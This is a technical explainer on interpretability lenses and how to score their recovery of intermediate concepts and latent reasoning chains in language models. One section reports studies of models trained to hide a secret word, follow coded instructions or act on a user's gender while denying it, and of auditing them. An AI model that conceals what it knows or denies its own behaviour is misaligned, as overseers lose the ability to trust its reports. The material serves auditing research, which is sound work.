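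The hardest condition to meet is fitting each lens on comparable data. The logit lens needs none, the usual J-lens recipe needs 128,000 tokens, and training the tuned lenses in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* took about 65 million, roughly 500 times as many. Using the same amount for the tuned lens and the J-lens would either leave the tuned lens with too little data or add weeks of unnecessary fitting for the J-lens. It makes more sense to draw both samples from the same kind of text and increase each until the recovery rate stops improving.

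Lenses that are fitted in the same way can be matched exactly. The paired lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* share their fitting prompts and skip the same first four positions. Wang and Reid used the same 1,000 WikiText prompts for all three of their models and skipped the first 16 positions in each. They also compared states at equal distances from the layer that the lens targets, because a J-lens gets weaker with distance. Otherwise, a model with more layers could seem to represent less only because its lens was applied further from its target layer.

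## Scoring the recovery of a whole chain of reasoning steps

The recovery rates described so far score each target separately, even when a prompt has two intermediate concepts. Some problems need a sequence of intermediate values, and an experimenter may want to know whether a model went through all of them. This question comes up most often with latent reasoning models, which work through a problem in internal vectors instead of written steps.

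An ordinary reasoning model writes a chain of thought, and each token becomes part of its input. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the final-layer vector at one position back as the input at the next, without converting it to a token, and repeats this a fixed number of times before it writes the answer. Two common training methods are Coconut and CODI. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. CODI trains one model to solve problems both ways and aligns the internal states from the two just before the answer.

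The fed-back vectors come from the layer where the model normally chooses its next token, so most researchers read them with the logit lens. This produces one ranked list of tokens for each latent position, and the experimenter has to decide how to combine several lists and several targets into one result.

### Four rules for combining steps

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) includes an arithmetic problem in which someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to give the total time. The expected chain is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

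| Rule | The chain counts as recovered if |
|---|---|
| Any | At least one value is in the top $k$ at some position |
| All | Every value is in the top $k$ at some position |
| In order | Every value is in the top $k$, at positions that follow the order of the calculation |
| Own position | Every value is in the top $k$ at a position chosen for it in advance |

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of lens. Suppose a lens recovers each of $n$ steps with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

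$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - (1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

If the lens finds each of three steps independently with probability $p = 80\%$, the "any" rule gives 99.2% and the "all" rule gives 51.2%. With five steps, "all" falls to 33%, although the lens is no worse at finding a single step. Real steps are rarely independent. If the lens always finds either all three steps or none, both rules give 80%. If it never misses more than one of the three on the same problem, "all" gives 40% and "any" gives 100%. The rate for single steps therefore doesn't determine the rate for chains, so a paper needs to report both.

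For a simple sequence of values $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the ordered rule requires positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$ with $\mathrm{rank}_{t_j}(w_j) \le k$ for every $j$. The rule is looser for the crossword problem, because 30 and 40 don't depend on each other and only have to come before 70.

The definition must also allow for values that appear more than once. In another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, the intermediate values are 17 and then 39. The highest-ranked number is 39 in the second list, 17 in the third and 39 again in the fifth. The chain passes the rule above, but it would fail a rule based on where each value first appears.

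Testing each value at its own position works only if the model stores its steps in predictable places. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found such places in a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They filled 20 templates with different numbers to make three-step problems. One problem describes a team of 3 that recruits 5 people, after which every member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values, 8 and 16, appeared in the third and fifth latent vectors. Across the prompts, the first and second intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions, even when the model's answer was wrong.

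An experimenter could use those two positions as a strict test, but would have to choose them using separate prompts. The test would also penalize a model that solved a differently structured problem correctly but stored its values elsewhere.

### The size of the chain search

With $k = 10$ at six positions, an experimenter can form $10^6$ sequences by picking one token from each list. Single-target chance levels don't measure how often such a search succeeds by accident, because that rate depends on how much choice the scoring rule allows.

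As an illustration, suppose that every list holds ten numbers drawn at random from 100 plausible ones, and that the expected chain has three values. Each value then has a 10% chance of being in any one list. The four rules give very different chance levels:

| Rule | Chance of recovering the chain |
|---|---|
| Any | 85% |
| All | 10% |
| In order | 1.6% |
| Own position | 0.1% |

The 1.6% is the probability of at least three successes in six tries at 10% each. If we go through the lists from left to right, looking only for the next value still needed, each list is one try, and the chain is complete after three successes.

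These figures assume that the experimenter fixed the chain in advance. An experimenter who instead accepts any correct arithmetic that ends in the model's answer has far more ways to succeed. Two lists of ten numbers give 100 pairs, and the four basic operations turn these into at least 400 equations, of which only one needs a result that appears in the next list. Some match is likely even if the lists contain only random numbers, so the experimenter has to run the same search on chains or lists that should fail.

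### Early readings of hidden steps

One of the earlier attempts to read hidden steps used filler characters instead of latent vectors. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter model on a version of 3SUM, which asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Some training examples spelled out the intermediate sums, and others had filler in their place.

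When the model produced filler, the logit lens in the first two layers mostly gave numbers from the calculation. The filler character began to rank first in layer 3 and dominated in layer 4, where the hidden step often ranked second. A top-1 cutoff at the last layer would therefore have missed the steps that a top-2 cutoff found.

Bharadwaj then recovered a readable chain by taking the highest-ranked token other than the filler at each step. This didn't reduce the model's accuracy. However, the procedure feeds each chosen token back to the model, which had also learned to write out its steps, so after a few real steps the model may have just continued a written solution. Leaving the filler in the input and recording the second-ranked token at every position would avoid this.

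*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method of the same name, gave an early recovery rate for latent vectors. For problems the model answered correctly, the paper compared the top 5 tokens with the intermediate results in the reference solution. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three.

The paper doesn't specify how it combined the steps, and the meaning of its figures depends on the rule it used. If 75.0% is the share of three-step problems with every value found, and the steps are independent, each step would have a rate of about 91%. If 75.0% is instead the average rate for single steps, the same assumption implies that all three values would be found on only about 42% of those problems.

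Other papers give selected examples. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares seven latent vectors with the model's token embeddings and reads off 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15, the complete solution in the right order. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists the top 5 tokens for GPT-2 with six latent steps. On a problem about sheep, the intermediate values 80 and 160 appear in the second and fourth vectors. Both examples would pass a strict rule, but selected examples can't show how often a model passes it.

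### When the answer doesn't need the latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made the most systematic attempt to turn such examples into a rate. They used Coconut and CODI to train GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reason with six latent vectors. The training and test problems came from three datasets:

- GSM8k-Aug contains school arithmetic problems with reference solutions of one to eight steps.
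- PrOntoQA asks whether a statement follows from a list of made-up category rules.
- ProsQA is similar but has more misleading paths through the rules.

Before decoding anything, they tested whether the models needed their latent vectors. They inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning after zero to five vectors and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six. The table shows how much of the reasoning a model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing, and includes models that write out their steps for comparison.

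| Model | GSM8k-Aug | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama, written steps | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the two logic datasets, the latent models almost always reached their final answer without any latent vectors. Replacing each vector with its average over other problems changed accuracy there by at most 0.2 percentage points, but lowered it by 5.8 to 31.5 points on GSM8k-Aug. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer with or without latent reasoning, and the two modes did about equally well on the logic datasets. They conclude that the latent models' advantage on these tasks probably comes from training on worked solutions.

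The search for chains covered only GSM8k-Aug because a chain decoded from the logic problems would have been hard to interpret. Even on GSM8k-Aug, the Llama model trained with Coconut needed less than a quarter of its latent reasoning on average, and averaging its vectors lowered its score by only 5.8 points. Any steps recovered from that model may therefore often come from positions that its answer didn't need.

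### Searching for the expected chain

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the final-layer vectors and kept the top 10 tokens at each latent position. Their examples show seven lists because the marker that starts latent reasoning also produces a vector. Taking one token from each list, the search covers ten million sequences. For a number that spans several tokens, they accepted the first token that is a nonzero integer. They ignored operators such as "+", which rarely appeared in the lists.

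The search works backward:

1. Check that the correct final answer is in the top 10 at the answer position.
2. Look for the numbers that the last step combines at earlier positions.
3. If one of those numbers is itself the result of a step, look for that step's numbers at positions before it.
4. Accept the chain only if every step is complete.

This is an ordered version of the "all" rule. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also accepted alternative correct solutions, so each problem had one to ten chains, with a median of five. In a looser version, numbers from the question could count as found without appearing in any list.

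| Criterion, correct answers only | GPT-2 with Coconut | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Every number must be in the lists | 65% | 8% to 17% |
| Numbers from the question count as found | 93% | 65% to 71% |

GPT-2 with Coconut had a rate of 54% when scored against only the original reference solution, with no free numbers. On the crossword problem, its lists contained 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, then 70. The other models' lists mostly contained results such as 30 and 40 but not the numbers used to compute them, so their rates depend heavily on the looser rule.

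The looser rule is reasonable, since a model can attend to the question and doesn't have to copy its numbers into a latent vector. But the rule makes short problems very easy to pass. If a problem has one step, its operands are in the question and its result is the answer, so a correct answer passes without any information from the latent vectors. A two-step problem usually requires only one intermediate value from them. The rates would be easier to interpret if they excluded one-step problems.

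#### Incorrect answers and random chains

For incorrect answers, the search found a correct chain 24% to 36% of the time under the looser rule. In these cases, the lists also contained an incorrect chain that ranked higher. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the gap between correct and incorrect answers as evidence that the models often follow the expected solution.

The rule produces part of the gap. Problems that the models got right always pass the first check, but only 46.5% to 56.0% of the problems they got wrong had the correct answer in the top 10. The rest failed before the search reached a latent vector. The search therefore found the chain for at least 43% of the wrong answers that passed. Comparing those answers with correct answers to problems of the same length would be a better test of how the latent vectors differ.

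To measure the chance level, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five chains with the same number of steps, taken from other problems. At least one of the five passed only 2% to 8% of the time. Five attempts make a fair comparison because the median number of accepted solutions was also five. The result shows that an arbitrary chain usually can't be found in the top 10 lists.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the model merely represents many numbers related to the question. Chains from other problems mostly use other numbers, so they would score low even if that were true. A harder control would combine the same numbers incorrectly. For the crossword problem, it could use 10 × 8 = 80, 5 × 3 = 15 and 80 + 15 = 95, and check only whether 80 and 15 appear in the latent lists.

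#### Chains that the search misses

The search also fails on some chains that the models probably follow. In one example, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46. Judging by its lists, the model seems to have added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared. In another, the reference solution writes 30% as 30/100, but the list contained 30 and not 100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are, although the free numbers and the first-token rule can also cause the search to count false chains as recovered.

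The cutoff of 10 also affects the four models differently. For three of them, the top 10 tokens held at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. For Llama with CODI, it took the top 5,000 tokens to reach that share.

Recovery fell sharply for longer solutions, from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for GPT-2 with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. If every step had the same independent chance of recovery, the two-step rates would imply about 98% and 67% at five steps. The longer chains must contain steps that are harder to recover, perhaps because six latent vectors leave too little room for them.

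#### Finding a chain without a reference

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to reconstruct the model's chain of steps without knowing the expected chain. They took the highest-ranked number at each position as the result of a step and searched for numbers and operations that could produce it. Because many equations fit by chance, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the result in the ranked list changed as the equation implied.

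For example, both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10 could explain a 17. The first equation predicted the new result in all three tests, and the second in only one. Both would pass under a rule that requires one successful test.

The search covered 460 problems with distinct, single-token numbers. For correct answers from GPT-2 with Coconut, the share with a complete verified chain fell from 93% when each step had to pass one test to 84% with two and 67% with all three. The model and the lists stayed the same, so the drop came from the stricter check.

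### Steps that disappear from longer chains

School arithmetic problems often have several valid solutions. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoided this by training small CODI models on a calculation with one defined sequence of intermediate values. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to calculate

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

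"Mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is $s_2 = 5$, because 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves a remainder of 5. The answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. This problem has two hops (updates).

Liang and Pan measured the probability the logit lens gave each correct value, averaged over layers and test problems. On two-hop problems, $s_2$ had an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six latent positions. The last input instead went almost directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with $s_2$. On three-hop problems, both intermediate values usually appeared, the first early and the second near the end of the latent reasoning.

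With four or more hops, and even with 31, only the last one or two intermediate values were clearly readable. Increasing the number of latent vectors to as many as 20 didn't reliably make the earlier values readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this partly to how much the answer depends on the earlier calculation. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so it merges every ten earlier values into one result. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values in this way. A model can therefore often get the answer from a rough summary of the early steps and the last few inputs.

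With a prime modulus, no multiplier merges values, so every earlier distinction can still affect the answer. The late intermediate values also disappeared from the lists in this case. On sequences of up to 32 numbers, accuracy was 44% for modulus 50 but only 8% to 9% for the primes 41, 43 and 47. Some composite moduli were also difficult, such as 49, where only 6 of the 48 multipliers merge values and accuracy was 20%.

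#### What a rank measure would have changed

The recovery rate depends on the rule for combining steps. Suppose that on every five-hop problem, only the last of the four intermediate values can be recovered from a model's internal states. The recovery rate is then 100% under "any", which would suggest successful step-by-step reasoning, but 25% as an average over steps and 0% under "all".

Ranks would add information that an average probability leaves out. An average of 0.36 could mean that the correct value had a probability of 0.36 in every reading, which would always put it first or second, or that it was almost certain in 36% of readings and absent from the rest. With a cutoff of 2, the recovery rate per reading would be 100% in the first case and could be as low as 36% in the second. An early value with a probability near zero might also still rank third or fourth. That is less likely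 because Liang and Pan's linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect each value, also failed to find the early steps in longer problems.

But the common top-10 cutoff could have hidden the main result. There are only 50 possible values, so a random ranking puts the correct one in the top 10 20% of the time. Over six independent latent positions, the chance that this happens at least once is 74%. A four-hop problem has three intermediate values, so random rankings would satisfy the "all" rule, which requires finding all three, about 40% of the time. A cutoff of 1 reduces the chance level to 11% for one value and about 0.1% for all three.

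A rule that searches every latent position also treats all of them as equally good evidence. On two-hop problems, Liang and Pan replaced the vector at one position with the vector from a problem with a different $s_2$ but the same last input. This changed the model's answer to the other problem's answer in 80% of cases at the first latent position but never at the sixth, although $s_2$ was still readable there.

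## Judging what a recovered token shows

A high rank doesn't establish that a model uses a concept, as the sixth latent position in Liang and Pan's experiment shows. The table lists four claims that people make about a recovered token, from weakest to strongest, using the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs as an example.

| Claim | What it means in the example | Evidence needed beyond a high rank |
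|---|---|---|
| This lens can read the token | "Spider" reaches the top $k$ | A measured chance level |
| The state carries the concept | The state is different when the prompt implies a spider | Controls for the prompt's wording, its topic and the coming output, and ideally a second method that finds the same concept |
| Later layers use the concept | Removing the spider direction changes what those layers compute | An intervention that does more than the same change along a control direction |
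| The model reasons by means of the concept | The model goes from webs to a spider, and from a spider to "8" | A replacement concept that leads to its own correct answer, at layers where the model doesn't yet have the answer |

To reason with a concept, a model must use it in its later layers, which requires the state to carry it. But a state can carry a concept in a form that a particular lens misses, so a failed recovery test doesn't refute the claims that the state carries the concept, that later layers use it, and that the model reasons with it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for exploring models' internal states, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank high.

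### False positives

A word can rank high because the prompt contains it, and merely mentioning a word has almost as much effect as telling the model to think about it. Leaving the word out doesn't fully solve this, because a phrase such as "spins webs" is closely tied to "spider" in ordinary text. A better check is to vary the clues, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they built a separate detector for each intermediate concept. For each one, they averaged the model's states over prompts that imply the concept through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The resulting detector is unlikely to depend on any one phrase.

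Words on the same topic also tend to rank highly together. When a model had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list, its J-lens output included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". An experimenter whose target was "whale" would have counted this as a success, although the state may have represented only sharks or the sea. Checking the ranks of control words from the same category would reveal the problem.

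The state may really contain an associated word that plays no part in the answer. Nanda gives the example of Michael Jordan in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. When the model reads the name, it looks up both "Chicago" and "basketball", and both may rank high, but it doesn't need "Chicago" to answer a question about his sport.

The model's upcoming output can also affect which tokens rank highly. Lincroft and colleagues show logit lens results at layer 20 for a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. "France" could rank highly here even if the model never worked out the country as an intermediate step. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, a possibility Nanda raises for similar prompts. In that case, a state that represents Paris would also give "France" a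 high score.

### False negatives

Many concepts have no token of their own. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and whoever reads the results has to notice that they belong together. Similarly, a model that splits numbers into digits may well have a direction for twenty-two, but it has no vocabulary entry for it.

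The lens can also miss a concept that has a suitable token, if the model holds the concept in a format the lens doesn't read. In the line-width experiment, the J-lens lists contained no numbers while the model broke its lines at the right place. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens vectors to replace every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties, but the line breaks didn't move. The same replacement changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when they asked for the line width, and from "F" to "S" when they asked for the first letter of the number. The model therefore seems to hold the width in two formats, and the lens reads only the one the model uses to answer questions.

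A linear probe can help identify concepts that the lens misses. If a probe detects a concept on new prompts and the lens does not, the state contains it in a form that the lens can't decode. But the model may never use that information, so the probe shows only that it is present.

A target token can be missing from the list because other tokens rank above it. The tuned lens often ranks likely outputs at the top, and in any lens, different spellings of one word can take up several places. A short list may also be too small to include everything in the state. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position in the middle layers, so a list of ten could show at most about 40% of them.

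Their estimate comes from sparse decomposition, a method that can reduce crowding. It approximates the state as a sum of a few J-lens vectors. Once the set includes "Paris", adding "paris" improves the approximation very little, so the method tends to select a different concept next. Sorting by score does not correct for this overlap. An experimenter who suspects crowding can check whether the target appears in the decomposition, but this is a different test from rank and needs its own chance level.

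### Reading the list without knowing the answer

A recovery test checks the position of the target token in a top-$k$ list and ignores the other $k - 1$ entries. Suppose a lens produces 100 lists of ten tokens, and each list contains its target. The recovery rate is 100%, but only 100 of the 1,000 entries are targets. The other 900 could be closely related words or nonsense without changing the rate.

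Recovery measures recall, the share of known targets that appear in the lists. An auditor looking for hidden information in a model doesn't know the target and has to decide which listed words to take seriously. The auditor therefore also needs precision, the share of listed words that are correct or at least useful.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list of recovered tokens could include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them. They also couldn't interpret the top tokens at some positions, and don't know whether those tokens are noise, fragments of concepts with no single-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognize.

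#### Models that hide a word

When researchers train a model to keep a secret, they know the target token in advance. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gave hints about its own single-token secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the test prompts, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

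They applied the logit lens at layer 32, where the secret often appeared, and averaged each token's probability over all positions in the model's response. They then removed every word the model had written, since none of those could be the secret. The table shows how often the remaining top words included the secret, compared with asking the model directly and with having a second model guess from the hints.

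| Method | Success on a single response | Success on at least one of ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35% | 75% |
| Second model guesses from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, Pass@10, the 10 is the number of responses, not a rank cutoff. The 75% figure means that 15 of the 20 secret words reached the top five in at least one response. Someone who didn't know the secrets would have had up to 50 candidates per model to choose from, five from each response.

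The second model did better than the lens because the hints were good. The lens results still show that the secret was often readable from the model's states. Searching each model's lists for the other 19 secret words would show how much of the success came from common nouns that rank high whatever the secret is.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, came closer to a real audit. They gave lens tokens to a small language model that had not been given the secret and measured how often it guessed correctly. Some of the audited models hid a word, some followed a coded instruction, and some acted on the user's gender while denying that they had this information.

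On ordinary prompts, the tokens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings compared with seeing only the prompt and response. As a control, the researchers read the same kind of tokens from the original model, before it learned the secret. Those tokens gave no benefit and sometimes misled the auditor, except in the case of the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control is good evidence that the useful tokens came from the secret and not from the prompt.

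Correct tokens didn't always lead to a correct guess. One method, which compares a state directly with the model's token embeddings, sometimes listed words for both genders. A recovery test for "female" would count such a list as a success, but the auditor could easily choose the wrong gender.

The lens also worked less well when the prompts asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without representing the secret internally, so its states carried the secret in only some of the responses. When the states don't carry the secret, a miss is the correct result. On these prompts, starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" worked better than any lens. Methods that write the beginning of a turn succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender.

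#### Scoring a whole list for relevance

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a list instead of checking for one. They studied 33 models, each given extra training on a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. They tested whether the subject was readable even while a model processed unrelated text.

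1. They ran the model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and saved the states at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, they subtracted the original model's states from the trained model's and averaged the differences over the samples.
3. They turned each average difference into a token list, either with the logit lens or with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words and reads which word the model would repeat next.
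4. A grader model marked each of the top 20 tokens as relevant or irrelevant. It had a description of the training subject and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English ones.

The score is the share of relevant tokens at the best position $j$:

$$\text{relevance} = \max_{j} \frac{\text{number of relevant tokens at position } j}{20}$$

Patchscope scores ranged from 20% to 80% (4 to 16 relevant tokens out of 20), depending on the model and the type of training. Logit lens scores were lower. The baseline scores came from token lists for the models' ordinary average states, with nothing subtracted.

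Relevance is closer to what an auditor needs than recovery is, but this grader knew the answer. For one model that had learned false facts about cakes, the list included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". "Culinary" would help any auditor, but "science" looks relevant mainly to someone who already knows that the training documents presented baking as a science, and none of these words reveals a false fact. Taking the best of five positions also raises the score. Grading each list against another model's training subject would show how many tokens a generous grader accepts by chance.

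Minder and colleagues therefore ran a second test with an agent, which was another language model. They didn't tell it the training subject, but gave it the token lists and let it send some prompts to both versions of the model. A grader then scored the agent's description of the subject from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
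|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Token lists and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The results show that an auditor who didn't know the answer could find the general subject for most of the models, but the important details for less than a third of them. They don't show how much the tokens contributed on their own, because the agent had steered text as well as the lists. Steered text is what the model writes when the experimenter adds the average difference to its states.

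The subject of these models' training is also unusually easy to detect in their internal states. Minder and colleagues think narrow training teaches a model to represent its subject constantly, because every example involves it. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened the traces considerably, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Models trained on the guessing game were among the 33.

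Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where lenses were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated data to the training. The 20 models in the first guessing-game experiment were trained only on game conversations, so their recovery rates are probably also higher than an auditor could expect for a secret learned in ordinary training.

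### Removing a direction

Ablation tests whether later layers depend on something by removing it. Let $v_w$ be the fixed vector that the logit lens or J-lens assigns to token $w$. To ablate it, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its output probabilities.
2. Remove the part of the intermediate state $h$ that points along $v_w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{\langle v_w, h \rangle}{\langle v_w, v_w \rangle}\, v_w$$

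3. Run the remaining layers on $h'$.
4. Measure how much the output probabilities changed, for example with the KL divergence.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses in this way on the six prompt sets. On the multihop prompts, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. The paper's main text describes ablation at the reading position, but the plot's caption describes it at all positions, so anyone repeating the test should vary the positions.

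The J-lens has a built-in advantage here because its vectors come from derivatives that measure effects on late layers. The result is still informative because those derivatives are averaged over unrelated text and might not have mattered on these prompts.

The size of the change doesn't show what caused it. A large divergence could mean that the model lost the concept or that the damaged state disrupted its processing. The divergence could also be small because the model doesn't use the concept or has another copy of it elsewhere. Nanda expects J-lens vectors to be noisy, so an ablation would remove only part of the concept. He thinks such errors matter more for interventions than for reading a list of tokens.

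### Swapping one concept for another

A swap is a more specific test because it should produce a particular new answer. If a model computes the number of legs from the concept "spider", replacing that concept with "ant" should change its answer from 8 to 6.

The experimenter first estimates how much of each concept's vector the state contains. Let $v_s$ be the vector for "spider" and $v_t$ the vector for "ant". The amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the ones that bring $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ as close as possible to the state. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state alone:

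$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)(v_s - v_t)$$

Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the state is $h = (4.6, 0.8, 2)$. The state contains 4 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant", and a third component that belongs to neither. Swapping the two amounts gives $(3.4, 3.2, 2)$, with 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The lens score before normalization falls from 4.6 to 3.4 for "spider" and rises from 3.4 to 4.6 for "ant". The third component, which could represent anything else in the prompt, is still 2.

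Gurnee and colleagues made this change at every token position, and the model's answer to the spider question changed from 8 to 6. On 50 factual questions with one unstated intermediate step, the swap moved the answer implied by the new concept to first place in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors succeeded less often on all three models.

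Swaps can also test vectors for longer phrases. Gong and colleagues report that swaps on Llama-3.1-8B succeed 45.5% of the time along Concept Lens vectors and 3.6% of the time along random directions. This is evidence that the vectors capture something the model uses, not just something that ranks highly.

However, random directions are a fairly easy control to beat. Minder and colleagues point out that a random vector may have almost no effect because later layers are insensitive to most directions. In their ablations, the control was the difference between two real states, which had a larger effect than a random vector. For a swap, the vector of an unrelated concept would be a similarly demanding control.

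*PatchLens* uses a coarser intervention called activation patching, which replaces an entire state with one from another prompt. Copying the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum switches the model's prediction from "Rome" to "Paris", so the copied state evidently carries enough information to change the answer. But that state includes "France", "Paris" and everything the lens can't read, so the result doesn't show which of these affected the prediction.

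### Most of a concept's vector has little effect

A state can carry a concept in a form that the model hardly uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to talk about the concept, saved the state just before its reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could best reproduce and the remainder.

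The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance (its squared length), so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. This part and the remainder were each used for swaps in a task where the model thinks of an item from a category, such as sports, and then names it. One swap replaced "soccer" with "rugby". A swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five outputs.

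| Direction of the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The remainder might have had its small effect by causing later layers to write the concept back along the J-lens directions. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values at every layer and position. The success rate fell from 5% to zero.

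A linear probe could therefore identify a concept mostly from information that hardly affects the model's output. But the naming task favours the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues designed to find directions that make a model output a word. They also rescaled every swap to the same size, which is fair for comparing directions but makes the J-lens part much larger than it is in the original vector.

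A similar test used 90 two-step reasoning questions in which the model never says the concept. Each detector, built from varied clues, was split into a J-lens part and a remainder. The J-lens part explained roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it produced the new answer on 61% of trials, compared with 60% for ordinary J-lens vectors and 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the J-lens amounts were held fixed. This is stronger evidence than the naming task provides, and it also shows that the remainder can matter more when the model has to use the concept.

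### Does the model reason with the concept?

A swap could change the answer directly, without involving reasoning, if the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8" and the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by starting the swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the answers. If the concept vectors worked only because they contained the answers, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

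Another way to test for reasoning is to make the same swap in several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about capital, language and continent to China's, and it did in Gurnee and colleagues' example. Across 16 kinds of question, including ones about months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words, whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present in the original states.

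The couplet about the soldier is harder to explain by the similarity between a concept and its answer. Replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model must have used the planned rhyme to choose that word.

The same concept can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages without naming their language, and used the J-lens to replace the language with a different one. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French":

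| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Detects the French sentence | Detects the French sentence |

"Spanish" was readable during all four tasks, and across the eight passages the language name appeared at similar rates in each task. A recovery test would find no difference between the tasks, although the model used this representation in only two of them. An experimenter who shows that a model uses a concept in one task therefore can't assume that the model uses it in another.

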